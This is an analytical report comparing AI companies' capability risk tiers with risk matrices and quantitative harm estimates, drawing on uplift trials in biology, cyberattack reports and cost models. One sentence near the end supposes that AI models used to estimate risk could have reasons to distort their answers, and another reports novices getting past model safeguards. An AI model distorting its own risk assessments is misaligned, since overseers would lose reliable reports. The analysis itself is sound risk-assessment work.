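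Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel found another flaw, which JPT summarises. The ranking of two hazards can depend on whether a high or a low score means worse. In their review of 30 oil and gas papers that used risk matrices, a higher score meant a worse hazard in 25 papers and a lower score did in the other five. Suppose an analyst rates probability and severity from 1 to 5, with 5 the worst, and multiplies the two. A frequent but mild hazard rated 5 and 1 scores 5, and a hazard rated 3 and 3 scores 9, so the second ranks as worse. If the analyst reverses the scale so that 1 is the worst, the first hazard's ratings become 1 and 5 and the second's stay at 3 and 3. The scores are still 5 and 9, but the lower score is now worse, so the first hazard ranks as worse.

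The worst failures may be less common in practice than in theory. Vatanpour and colleagues built a matrix for 12 infections that Canadians could have caught from blood transfusions. More frequent infections were usually milder, with a rank correlation of −0.81, and this kind of negative correlation can cause Cox's problem. Yet the matrix correctly separated the low risks from the medium ones. It made mistakes only after the team added hypothetical infections that followed the trend in the real data. However, its Low category included risks that differed a thousandfold. The team advised people to keep using matrices, but not to let them drive decisions. That advice seems fair, though the test was small, with only 12 infections and none rated above medium.

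### Which of these problems affect AI risk tiers?

Most AI companies don't use a grid. OpenAI, Anthropic and Amazon set conditions on what a model can do, which is closer to a cutoff on a single scale. If a condition concerns one ability, a model above the cutoff is better at it than a model below, apart from errors in testing. Multiplying two ratings can't reverse that order, because there is only one rating.

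| Problem with risk matrices | Does it affect capability tiers? |
|---|---|
| Very different risks share a label | Yes, especially in the top tier |
| Moving a boundary slightly changes the label | Yes, for models near the boundary |
| Assessors interpret the categories differently | Yes |
| The ranking depends on the numbers given to the labels | Only if someone averages, adds or multiplies tiers |
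| The smaller danger gets the higher label | Not if the tier ranks a single ability, but possible with "or" |
| The ranking is worse than chance | Only if the tier stands for two factors that move in opposite directions |

An "or" definition brings back part of the geometric problem because it is equivalent to a grid with one ability on each axis, where the boundaries are also straight lines. A model just short of both boundaries, like C in the earlier example, can be more dangerous than one that barely crosses one of them.

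Some companies combine several factors. Google DeepMind's 2025 thresholds required assessors to consider both what a model could do and how much harm would follow. If a company rated such factors separately and multiplied the ratings, the ranking of hazards could depend on the arbitrary numbers assigned to each rating. Suppose it rated three factors from 1 to 4. A hazard rated 4, 1 and 1 would score 4, and a hazard rated 2 on all three would score 8. Changing the top rating from 4 to 10 would keep the ratings in the same order, but the first hazard would now score 10 and rank above the second.

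Krisper also objects to an engineering method that lowers the scores of hazards that are easy to detect, since detecting a hazard doesn't make it less severe. The objection is weaker for AI misuse, where a company that notices an attack early may be able to stop it. But the score should then reflect how often the company would stop such attacks.

Risk matrices may become more common in AI. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), established safety standards define risk as a combination of severity and likelihood, and matrices are a common way to combine the two when analysts have only qualitative ratings. The EU's Code of Practice already calls for companies to estimate both and allows verbal labels. If companies use a conventional risk matrix to do this, Cox's criticism will apply in full.

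### Tiers as triggers

Ordinal labels work well for triggering a fixed response, which is how companies mainly use them. A rule such as "if a model is High or above, protect it against theft" depends only on the order of the tiers, so it requires the same protection whether High is assigned the number 1 or 3.

The labels also support simple statements about order within one domain and one version of a framework, such as how many of a company's models are High or above, or when the company first rated a model Critical. They can't help a company decide which of two High models to spend more on. Cox likewise considered matrices an unsound basis for dividing up a safety budget.

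A fixed response has to be strong enough for the most dangerous model in the tier. Suppose the company tolerates at most 1 unit of harm. Safeguards that prevent 90% of the harm would leave 0.11 units from the earlier model that would cause 1.1 and 9 units from the one that would cause 90, so they would be inadequate for the tier. Safeguards that prevent 99% would be enough for any model up to the boundary at 100, though preventing a tenth of the harm would be enough for the model at 1.1. The company accepts some unnecessary protection in return for a simple rule.

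This doesn't work in the top tier, Critical, because it has no upper limit, so no fixed percentage is enough for every model that might enter it. A company can promise to stop and review any model that reaches Critical, but it can't know in advance which safeguards will be sufficient.

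## Does a higher tier mean a higher risk?

Assessors could all agree that a model is High in biology and still be wrong about how dangerous it is. If they base the label on a written test, and novices using the model still can't grow a virus, a model one tier lower may be just as dangerous.

A label can also be correct by the company's own definition without matching the risk. Astra's Critical rating in cybersecurity is a judgement about what the model can do. To conclude that the model makes serious harm more likely, a reader also has to assume that:

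- people can get the help in practice that the model gave in tests
- attackers lacked that help and couldn't easily find it elsewhere
- attackers can get hold of the model
- safeguards will not stop them
- defenders will not gain as much from the model as attackers do

These assumptions can change the answer a lot. In an invented example, 200 groups a year attempt an attack and each has a 1% chance of success, so two succeed on average. A new model triples the chance for any group that gets its full help. If half the groups can get the model and safeguards block nine in ten of those from getting its full help, only ten groups benefit. The average rises from 2 successes to 2.2, an increase of 10% instead of the 200% expected if every group got full help. If defenders also use the model to halve every group's chance, the average falls to 1.1, which is lower than it was without the model, whatever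 the model's tier.

### Do models help novices make better plans?

In an uplift trial, researchers give some people a model and others only the internet, then compare how well they do. Anthropic ran one in 2025 while assessing Claude Opus 4. Groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and specialists from the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. People with only the internet scored 25% on average. Those who also had Opus 4, with its safeguards removed, scored 63%, or 2.53 times as much. Those who had Claude Sonnet 4, a weaker model, scored 1.70 times as much as the internet-only group.

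Anthropic had decided that an uplift of up to 2.8 times would keep the risk acceptable and that five times or more would add significant risk. Opus 4's uplift was below 2.8 times, but too close to it for Anthropic to rule out the higher tier. That caution was reasonable, because with so few participants the true uplift could plausibly have been anywhere from under 2 times to over 3.5.

The fivefold line made less sense. When the control group scores 25%, a perfect score is only four times as high, so no model could have reached it. (Anthropic also had an alternative line, a "raw uplift" of 0.8. If that means a gain of 80 percentage points, it was out of reach too.)

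All participants made critical errors, including those with Opus 4. The trial therefore supports a High label as a precaution, but it doesn't show that the model enables a novice to make a weapon. Anthropic said that it didn't know how uplift in such a test translates to the real world.

*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger trial by Amazon. It had 527 participants with little relevant training and covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Some participants planned an attack with help from an unreleased model, some had only internet search, and some made a plan without the model and then revised it with its help. The experts who graded the plans didn't know which ones the model had helped with.

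The team counted uplift as material if it was statistically significant and was at least 10% of the scale on at least one measure. It had to meet both conditions for people who began with the model and for people who used it to revise. Only the radiological plans met this standard.

The quality of the model's instruction was a poor predictor of uplift. Experts rated its instruction as expert-level in 69% of chemical cases, 68% of radiological cases and 19% of biological cases. Only the radiological plans showed material uplift. A company that rates a model High because it teaches biology well could therefore be overestimating the risk. But the standard for material uplift was strict, and a model could fall short of it and still give moderate help.

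*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found a far larger effect. (An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of AI behind chatbots, and "in silico" means on a computer.) The team gave 57 biology novices difficult problems relevant to biosecurity, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with access to several models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without. The novices with models also beat experts on three of the four tests that experts had taken.

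The problems included the virology troubleshooting test that OpenAI and Anthropic use in their assessments. The result suggests that novices can get much of the knowledge that companies find in their models. But models working alone often did better than novices using them, so a company that tests only the model may overestimate what a novice would get from it.

### Do models help novices in the laboratory?

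According to METR (2026), OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of virology experts by early 2025 on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. That summer, the nonprofit Active Site tested whether o3 and other leading models could help novices do the lab work themselves.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial of 153 people with minimal laboratory experience. One group used the internet alone, and the other used the internet plus models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the companies' safety filters. Over eight weeks, participants worked alone with a harmless virus on tasks that resemble the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed all three tasks at the core of the process, as did five of the 76 without (6.6%).

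The models available in the trial included Claude Opus 4 and, for the last two weeks, GPT-5. As a precaution, Anthropic and OpenAI had treated these models as above their lower biological thresholds, so the trial is the closest we have to a direct check on those decisions. Its results give no sign that the models enabled novices to do the whole job.

The trial doesn't rule out that the models help, either. So few people finished that a trial of this size had only about a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds of success. People with models also got further. A larger share of them completed 21 of the 22 intermediate steps, and 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of the others, though that gap could still be due to chance. In an unplanned analysis, Hong and colleagues estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% range of 0.74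 to 2.62.

Modest gains on each task could compound. If an attack took five tasks, each with an uplift of 1.42, and the gains were independent, the total uplift would be about 5.8 times (1.42 to the power of 5). But the gains probably overlap, because someone who can do one task is more likely to manage the next. The estimated uplift for the three core tasks was only 1.32 in the same analysis.

| Trial | Participants | Task | Result with models | Bearing on a High label in biology |
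|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (2025) | Groups of 8–10 | Plan for acquiring a weapon | 2.53 times the control group's score | Supports it as a precaution |
| Gupta and colleagues | 527, about 140 of them in biology | Attack plan | No material uplift in biology | Counts against it for that model |
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 | Biology problems on a computer | 4.16 times as accurate (95% interval 2.63–6.87) | Supports it for knowledge, but not for laboratory skill |
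| Hong and colleagues | 153 | Laboratory work | 0.79 times as likely to finish the core tasks (95% interval 0.24–2.62) | Neither demonstrates it nor rules it out |

Experts had expected a much bigger effect in the laboratory. Before the results came out, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 people with strong forecasting records, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. According to Hong and colleagues, the forecast was that 12% of novices would finish the core tasks without models and 27% with them. Companies rely on similar expert judgement when they decide which test scores are worrying, so their thresholds may also be based on an overestimate of how much models help novices.

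Whether the result applies to newer models depends on why the 2025 models didn't help more. One explanation is that participants lacked tacit knowledge, the hands-on know-how that people can't easily learn from text. If so, a more knowledgeable model might not help much. But *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) examined the participants' conversations and found that the models had often given wrong advice. In one example, a mid-2025 model recommends the wrong DNA fragments and the wrong method for joining them, while a 2026 model gets both right. If bad advice was the main problem, a repeat of the trial with a model like Astra might find a much larger effect.

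*The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues that the simplest route to biological misuse requires only basic laboratory skills, so inexperience offers little protection. Anthropic's small laboratory trial in 2024 fits this view, since all eight participants did surprisingly well, including those without the model (*Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?*, Anthropic, 2025).

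This is worrying, but it only partly supports a High label, because the label depends on uplift, or how much the model adds to the danger. If novices can learn the skills from videos, the danger is greater than people thought, but the model adds less to it and could deserve a lower tier. Participants in both arms of the Active Site trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

### Do attackers need what the tier measures?

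Active Site gave its participants an equipped laboratory and materials, both of which a real attacker would have to find. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) acknowledges that better information alone may not be enough to overcome these obstacles. If most would-be attackers fail because they can't get a laboratory, a model that makes them better biologists will change little. Anthropic replies that cheaper DNA and standard laboratory kits have made materials easier to get, which would make knowledge matter more.

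In cybersecurity, attackers may be limited more by labour than by skill. On 24 November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. According to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, the NCSC said that the attackers exploited no new weaknesses and that their AI agents used tools any typical attacker could already get. AI had made the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC likewise expects AI to increase attackers' speed, scale and efficiency more than it changes their goals.

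Over the summer, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security tests. Even these leading models used basic methods in most cases, such as reusing exposed passwords, according to *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026).

The step from High to Critical could add little to everyday cybercrime but a great deal to the chance of a rare, severe attack. A criminal who breaks into poorly maintained networks with stolen passwords has little use for a model that can attack hardened systems through unknown flaws, but a group that wants to disable a well-defended power grid may need one badly.

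### The same model under different release conditions

How a company releases a model can matter as much as what the model can do. With open weights, anyone can download the model and run it on their own computers. Anterola and colleagues point out that users can then copy it, retrain it, remove its safety training and build it into automated attack tools. With public access, the model stays on the company's servers, where the company can filter requests and close accounts. With restricted access, only approved users can use it.

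| | Open weights | Public access | Restricted access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can use the model? | Anyone with suitable hardware | Any customer, and anyone who buys resold access | Approved users, unless someone steals the model or a login |
| Can users remove the safeguards? | Yes | No, but they may find ways around them | No, though the company may relax them for trusted users |
| Can the company see misuse? | Usually not | Often, though resellers can hide who is asking | More easily, because it knows its users |
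| Can it fix a mistake later? | No, because copies remain | Yes | Yes |

A wrong tier is therefore most serious for open weights. A company that underrates a model on its own servers can add filters the day it finds out, but it can't undo the error once it has published the weights. The downloaded model may also gain abilities it lacked when the company tested it, as people build better tools around it.

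Public access protects people only if the safeguards work. In the trial by Zhang and colleagues, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty in getting information relevant to misuse, despite the models' safeguards. That is a poor result, but the participants were novices working on test questions, which are less suspicious than an open request for help with a weapon. Only 11% of the participants used Claude Opus 4, the model Anthropic had released with its stricter protections.

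Restricted access can also give defenders a head start. Both Anthropic and OpenAI have offered strong hacking models to selected defenders first, so they can find and repair flaws before attackers have similar tools. This advantage may be hard to keep, because defenders have to make sure that a repair doesn't break anything, while attackers can fail many times with little consequence. In September, a senior NCSC official warned that defenders could not yet use AI as freely as attackers, and expected attacks to grow as a result.

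By then, software makers had been releasing patches at record rates for months, and attacks had not risen comparably. The NCSC reported the marked rise two months later. This order is consistent with defenders benefiting first and attackers catching up, but two reports are too few to establish that pattern.

### Which models have caused the harm so far?

Criminals were using AI to do serious harm before OpenAI or Anthropic had put any model in a raised tier for cybersecurity. Jackson and colleagues describe a criminal with limited technical skills who used an AI coding agent in early 2025 to steal data from 17 organisations in a month and demand ransoms of up to $500,000. By November 2025, Anthropic had found a Chinese state-sponsored espionage campaign in which AI did 80–90% of the tactical work. OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity three months later, when Anthropic's policy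 still had no cyber threshold.

Neither campaign was a catastrophe on the scale the frameworks are meant to prevent, so the companies may have been right not to assign a higher tier. But the campaigns show that a model below High, or with no tier at all, can still do considerable damage.

The NCSC linked the rise in autumn 2026 to attack software combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", who sell access to a company's model without permission. This suggests that widely available models account for much of the recent harm, but a reseller could be offering one of the most capable models on the market. If open models trail the leading closed models by several months, some could also by now match a model that OpenAI rated High in February, without OpenAI's safeguards.

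The record is also incomplete. Anthropic could investigate the 2025 campaigns because it can monitor its own service, but nobody has equivalent logs for a model running on a criminal's computer. Victims never report most losses to the authorities. Anterola and colleagues cite an estimate that cybercrime does about $500 billion in damage worldwide each year, while victims reported $16.6 billion in losses to the FBI in 2024. The figures cover different countries and costs, but the gap is too wide for reported losses to be a good guide to the total.

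Even a complete record would not show that top-tier models are harmless. If companies restrict their most capable models and the restrictions work, those models will cause little harm even if they would be very dangerous unrestricted. One week after reporting the rise, the NCSC warned in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) that the leading models' progress changes the risks for every organisation.

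Incident records are least useful for rare catastrophes. Suppose a model adds one percentage point to the yearly chance of a pandemic that kills a million people. On average it would kill 10,000 people a year, yet there would be a 97% chance of no such pandemic in three years. Three years without one would rule out, with 95% confidence, only a yearly chance above 63%. The lack of an AI-assisted biological catastrophe is therefore almost no evidence about whether a High label in biology is right. Incident records are more useful for common cyberattacks, which happen often enough for a change in their number to be informative.

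### Are the tiers supposed to measure risk?

Companies can reply that much of this criticism is misplaced, because most tiers rate what a model could do before any safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum defines capability thresholds as abilities that may pose an unacceptable risk "absent effective mitigation measures". It accepts that these thresholds measure risk less directly than estimates of likelihood and severity do, but argues that they are easier to assess. It says companies should use the threshold in biology mainly to decide whether a model needs further assessment or stronger safeguards.

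It makes sense to assign a model's tier without counting its safeguards. If the tier fell when the safeguards improved, the company could cite the low tier as a reason to remove them.

Under this approach, a higher tier doesn't necessarily mean a higher risk to the public. If every company matched its safeguards perfectly to its tiers, the remaining risk would be about the same in every tier. If a company overprotected its Critical models and neglected those just below High, the lower-tier models could be more dangerous. A customer or regulator who wants to know the remaining risk needs a separate assessment that accounts for the safeguards and how the company releases the model.

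However, the reply doesn't resolve the doubts about uplift. OpenAI's High tier in biology depends on whether the model "enables" novices to create known threats, and that depends on the people using the model as well as the model itself. If novices using the model without safeguards failed as often as novices without the model, in a trial large enough to detect a difference, the High label would be wrong by OpenAI's own definition.

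## Would continuous risk estimates work better?

A regulator can't learn from a tier how much harm an AI model is likely to do, so it might reasonably ask the company for a number. The company could give a continuous capability score, such as METR's time horizon, or a continuous estimate of harm, such as the expected damage in dollars per year. These are quite different, because a model with twice the time horizon of another may do ten times as much harm or no more at all, depending on who can use it, what they want and how well their targets defend themselves.

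### Capability scores without tiers

A capability score shows differences that a tier hides and how fast models are improving. Anterola and colleagues use such a score in their proposed threshold for automated AI research. They chose the Epoch Capabilities Index over METR's time horizon because, by May 2026, METR's test had few tasks left that the best models couldn't do. The research group Epoch AI calculates the index from many benchmarks and can add harder ones. A model would cross the threshold if its company's score had risen at least five times as fast as the past trend for at least three months.

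They tried this on Claude Mythos Preview. On Anthropic's own version of the index, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 145 in November 2025, and Mythos Preview scored 161 when it came out 134 days later. That is an increase of 43.6 points a year, 2.7 times the earlier Claude rate of 16.4 points a year and well short of five times.

The score also shows how close Anthropic came to the threshold, while a tier would have shown only that Anthropic hadn't reached it. At the old pace, Anthropic would have gained 6 points in those 134 days. It gained 16, or 10 more than expected. Five times the old pace for three months would have produced about 16 more than expected, so by this measure Anthropic was roughly 60% of the way to the threshold.

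However, the result depends heavily on the trend, which Anterola and colleagues based on two models, Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, although their method calls for fitting a line to a company's scores over time. There is also still no way of converting a 16-point gain into deaths or financial losses.

### Six steps to an estimate of harm

To estimate how much an AI model adds to expected harm, an analyst multiplies the number of attempts by the chance of success and the harm per success. The analyst does this once with the model and once without it, then subtracts the second result from the first.

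In an invented example, 100 criminal groups each attempt 20 ransomware attacks a year on small firms. One attempt in 20 succeeds and costs the victim $500,000, so the expected harm is $50 million a year. An AI model then attracts 20 more groups, lets every group attempt 30 attacks a year, and raises the success rate to 7%. The expected harm becomes 120 × 30 × 0.07 × $500,000 = $126 million a year, an increase of $76 million, or 152%. A company that measured only the success rate would have found a 40% increase.

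The hard part of making continuous risk estimates is finding real numbers. Murray, Barrett and colleagues at SaferAI, an organisation that studies how to manage AI risks, propose a six-step method in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025).

1. Analysts choose scenarios. They combine types of attacker, target and method, which gives 560 combinations in cybersecurity, and keep a few that are plausible and representative.
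2. They build a risk model of each scenario. It includes the number of attackers, the attempts each one makes, the chance of success at every stage and the damage.
3. They estimate a baseline for all of these quantities without AI, using statistics and reports of past incidents. A specialist then reviews the numbers.
4. They choose indicators of what an AI model can do, usually benchmark scores.
5. Experts estimate uplift. They look at a benchmark task and suppose that it is the hardest one an AI model can reliably solve. They then estimate, for example, the chance that a criminal group with this AI model could develop a certain kind of malware. After about five tasks of increasing difficulty, the analysts can draw a curve from benchmark score to probability.
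6. A computer aggregates the estimates. It draws a value for each uncertain quantity from the experts' ranges, calculates the harm and repeats this many times. The output is a range of outcomes with probabilities, such as a 10% chance of more than $1 billion in damage.

Murray and colleagues tested the third step by falsifying three of the 12 probabilities they sent to a reviewer, who objected to all three. This is encouraging, but the test involved only one reviewer and three false probabilities.

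For the fifth step, the experts answer alone, then discuss and revise their answers. They give a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lies in that range. One risk model can take up to a month of part-time work, so the team also had an AI model simulate several experts.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Barrett, Murray and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to nine scenarios. Nine cybersecurity experts helped estimate uplift, but according to Anterola and colleagues they covered only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized firms. For the other eight, the team used AI-generated estimates, which one human expert checked for implausible values.

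Benchmarks become too easy to be useful for continuous estimates, just as they do for tiers. One of the two main indicators in that work, from December 2025, was Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles. By July 2026, Anterola and colleagues had ruled it out because the best models solved about 93% of the puzzles.

### How a Bayesian network combines evidence

Aggregation gets harder when the quantities affect one another. In their paper on cyber thresholds, Jackson and colleagues propose handling this with a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each node is an uncertain variable and each arrow means that one variable changes the probabilities of another.

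The case study is phishing, in which attackers send fraudulent messages to trick people into giving away passwords or money. AI can make the messages more realistic, tailor them to the victim and send them automatically, but defenders can also use AI to detect them.

A small network with invented numbers shows the arithmetic. The analyst thinks there is a 30% chance that an AI model can write expert-level phishing messages. Recipients fall for 10% of expert-level messages and 2% of ordinary ones, and mail filters stop half of each kind. The chance that a message succeeds is 0.5 × (0.3 × 0.10 + 0.7 × 0.02) = 2.2%.

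The AI model then passes a writing test. The analyst believes a model with expert-level ability would pass 90% of the time and a model without it 20%. By Bayes' rule, the chance that this model has the ability rises to (0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 66%, and the chance that a message succeeds rises to 3.6%. The analyst can also calculate that filters that stopped 70% of messages would bring the figure back to 2.2%.

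Jackson and colleagues suggest that the last node in such a network could have states like Low, Medium, High and Intolerable. A company could therefore use a network and keep its tiers. If it defined High as a success rate above 3%, the writing test would have moved the model into High. Anyone who disagreed could trace the change to the test and to the assumed pass rates of 90% and 20%.

Large networks are much harder to fill in. A node that depends on ten yes-or-no variables needs a probability for each of their 1,024 combinations. The arrows also can't form a loop, so a standard network can't represent attackers and defenders who keep responding to each other.

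Analysts often simplify by treating the steps of an attack as independent, which can produce large errors. Suppose an attack has five steps and an AI model has a 50% chance of managing each. If the steps are independent, the whole attack succeeds about 3% of the time. If a model that can do one step can do them all, it succeeds 50% of the time. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) consider strong correlation likely, since a model that is good at writing malware is probably also good at hiding it. Their paper, *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, draws on a workshop with 22 experts. Murray and colleagues avoid part of the problem by asking experts for the chance of each step given that the earlier ones succeeded.

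### Where does $67.9 billion come from?

Anterola and colleagues have published an estimate of how much cybercrime damage a model as capable as Mythos Preview would add if anyone could use it. They start from $500 billion a year in worldwide damage without AI, divide it among ten kinds of attack, and then estimate the increase.

| Kind of attack | Yearly harm without AI | Extra attempts because of AI | Extra attempts that succeed | Added harm |
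|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing and account theft | $80 billion | 20% | 12% | $19.2 billion |
| Common malware | $40 billion | 15% | 12% | $7.2 billion |
| Business email fraud | $85 billion | 15% | 20% | $15 billion |
| Ransomware against smaller firms | $55 billion | 10% | 30% | $8.25 billion |
| Ransomware against large firms | $100 billion | 10% | 60% | $12 billion |
| Data theft from large firms | $50 billion | 10% | 60% | $6 billion |
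| Four kinds of advanced attack | $90 billion | 2–5% | 1% or less | $0.25 billion |
| Total | $500 billion | | | $67.9 billion |

The phishing estimate assumes 80 million attempts a year without AI and 20% more, or an extra 16 million, with it. If 12% of the extra attempts succeed, at a cost of $10,000 each, the total is $19.2 billion. The 60% in the rows for large firms comes from UK AISI's simulated corporate network, where Mythos Preview completed six out of ten attacks.

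They compare the total with a limit of $1 billion. To stay below it, a company would have to cut harmful use to about 1.5% (1 / 67.9) of what public access would allow.

Almost all the inputs are the authors' own guesses, which they call priors. They chose the numbers for the ten kinds of attack so that the harm would add up to $500 billion. That total has an outside source, but its 90% range is $100 billion to $1 trillion, and every result changes in proportion to the total.

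| Baseline | Added harm with public access | Share of public exposure that keeps harm under $1 billion | Added harm with vetted users only |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | $13.6 billion | 7.4% | $0.06 billion |
| $500 billion | $67.9 billion | 1.5% | $0.32 billion |
| $1 trillion | $135.8 billion | 0.7% | $0.63 billion |

The added harm varies tenfold, but public access exceeds the limit in every row. With the other guesses unchanged, public access would fall within the limit only if the baseline were below about $7.4 billion, which is less than half the losses victims reported to the FBI in 2024.

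The verdict is robust largely because the limit is so low. The limit is $1 billion, so AI exceeds it by adding more than 0.2% to the world's $500 billion of cybercrime. The limit also comes from California's law, where it applies to a single incident, while most of the $67.9 billion comes from crimes that cost $10,000 to $550,000 each. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge the mismatch and treat the limit as a rough reference point.

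A bigger problem with replacing tiers is that the estimate hardly depends on which AI model a company releases. It is $55.9 billion for a model at the level of GPT-5.5, which completed two out of ten simulated attacks, and still $49.9 billion, about fifty times the limit, for a model that completed none. The numbers for phishing, fraud and common malware stay the same whatever the model scores on the hacking test. OpenAI's tiers distinguish between these models better than the dollar figures do.

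The total depends on the structure of the calculation as well as its inputs. Anterola and colleagues apply the new success rates only to extra attempts, which assumes that existing attackers gain nothing from AI. If existing attackers also succeeded at the new rates in the six most common kinds of attack, the total would rise to about $164 billion.

By contrast, they raise the estimate by assuming that AI gives defenders no benefit. When they instead assume that defensive AI cancels the added harm in the first four rows of the table, the total falls to about $18 billion, still far above the limit. But defensive AI could also reduce existing crime. If it prevented 14% of the original $500 billion, it would offset the entire $67.9 billion of added harm.

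The result for vetted users is much less certain than the one for public access. It depends on guesses, including one that vetting removes 99.9% of the harm from the least skilled attackers. If the restrictions leaked a little over three times as much as assumed, the central estimate would exceed $1 billion. This uncertainty matters because a company deciding how to release a model most needs to know whether vetting works well enough.

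### Why is there no figure for biology?

Anterola and colleagues tried the same approach on biological weapons but stopped before giving a number. Cybersecurity analysts can correct a bad guess against a long record of incidents. There have been almost no attempts at sophisticated biological attacks, so nobody has observed how often a complete attack succeeds, and the casualty figures are hypothetical. Experts can estimate the number of attempts, the success rate and the casualties, but there is no record to check their estimates against.

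Analysts also lack a good indicator for step four. They want a test that models haven't saturated, that other researchers accept and that covers the whole path to an attack. In cybersecurity, UK AISI's simulated network comes close. In biology, the tests mostly measure knowledge that helps with planning and design, and no accepted test measures how much AI helps with the later physical stages.

The chance of completing an attack is the product of the chances at each stage. In an invented example, a group has an 80% chance of making a sound plan, a 10% chance of getting the materials and a 5% chance of producing a weapon, so it succeeds 0.4% of the time. An AI model that made the planning perfect would raise this to 0.5%, while one that doubled the chance at the last stage would raise it to 0.8%. Companies measure AI's help best at the stages where it can make the least difference.

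The product can also understate the risk if analysts consider only one way to complete a stage. If the group can try two independent ways of getting the materials, each with a 10% chance of success, it has a 19% chance of getting them.

Anterola and colleagues describe the threshold they would set if they had the data. Experts would estimate AI's effect at every stage of an attack, and a computer would combine the estimates in simulations. The threshold might be crossed if AI doubled the chance of a successful attack in at least a tenth of the simulations, provided that the increase came from the difficult physical stages. This rule would be precautionary, because the threshold could be crossed even if AI had a smaller effect in nine simulations out of ten.

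### Would assessors agree more about numbers?

Asking for numbers would probably make assessors look less reliable at first, because it would reveal disagreements that already exist but are hidden by verbal labels. When two people both call a danger "significant", one may mean a 2% chance and the other a 40% chance. The option "Unlikely" in Anthropic's staff survey hid differences of this kind.

Tiers can also exaggerate disagreement. If a company rates a model High when it is more than 50% likely to have crossed the threshold, two assessors who estimate 49% and 51% will choose different tiers even though they almost agree.

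The wording of safety frameworks is often loose enough that people can interpret it differently without noticing. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies on 65 criteria. All 12 scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate, often because they used words like "severe" or "acceptable" without any measurable condition.

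Numerical estimates have the advantage of being easier to refute. Murray and colleagues point out that a prediction of "significantly" more damage is hard to disprove, whereas flat losses would contradict a prediction of ten times the damage. In the trial of novices in a biology laboratory, forecasters expected AI to more than double the share of participants who finished the core tasks, but the share didn't rise. Had they predicted only that AI would give "meaningful" help, they could have defended the prediction by pointing to the gains on intermediate steps.

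The limited evidence on cyber risk suggests that experts differ a good deal. Murray and colleagues compared their AI-generated estimates with those of two groups of human experts and found that the AI's estimates closely matched one group's but not the other's. The later workshop paper by Jackson and colleagues concludes that expert groups differ enough that even the human estimates are an uncertain standard.

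Estimates can differ even more between methods. Anterola and colleagues put the chance that a capable attacker takes over a large firm's network at 60%, a figure from UK AISI's simulation. When they instead multiplied estimates for each step, taken from SaferAI's work on ransomware, they got 8.4%. They call the sevenfold gap an open question. Using the lower figure would reduce their total only from $67.9 billion to about $52 billion, because phishing and fraud dominate it.

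AI-generated estimates are more consistent. When SaferAI's simulated experts judged the same AI models from two hacking benchmarks, their answers differed by at most 3.6 percentage points. That is good reliability, but the estimates could still be wrong, because an AI model can make the same mistake every time. Jackson and colleagues also worry that the method is circular, because the AI models estimating the danger resemble the ones being assessed. They may share the same blind spots, or in future have reasons to distort the answer.

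Risk estimates can be useful even when assessors disagree about the total damage. Two risk models might produce estimates of $5 billion and $50 billion a year and still rank the same safeguard as the most effective. A company deciding where to spend its safety budget could act on that ranking, but a regulator with a $10 billion limit could not tell from the two estimates whether the AI model was acceptable.

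### Precision and tuning

Tiers have practical advantages. Staff can remember them, and outsiders can check whether a model rated High received the safeguards that the framework promises for that tier. An estimate of $67.9 billion doesn't trigger any action until someone sets a limit and decides what happens above it.

A precise number also looks better founded than it may be. Anterola and colleagues state their total to three significant figures, even though its largest input is uncertain by a factor of ten. They acknowledge this and say that they skipped the simulation that would have turned their single numbers into ranges, but people will quote the total without these caveats.

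A company that wanted a low risk estimate could get one without making any single implausible assumption. If the estimate is the product of ten uncertain quantities and the company sets each one 20% too low, the result is 89% too low (1 − 0.8^10). Applying a tier definition involves fewer choices that could be biased, though a biased reading of a word like "meaningful" can change the result a lot.

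Publishing the risk model is the remedy for tuning, because it lets outsiders check the assumptions. Readers can recalculate the total in the table above under different assumptions, whereas nobody outside OpenAI can repeat the "holistic judgment" behind one of its ratings. However, publishing a detailed risk model in full could show attackers which steps matter most. Participants in the workshop favoured sharing the general findings widely and keeping the sensitive details for trusted technical bodies.

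Even an honest risk estimate may be too high or too low, and the net error is hard to work out. No set of scenarios covers every way to do harm, which makes the total too low, while ignoring defensive uses of AI makes it too high. Someone enforcing a safety limit would want a figure that is unlikely to be too low, and an estimate with errors in both directions can't provide that.

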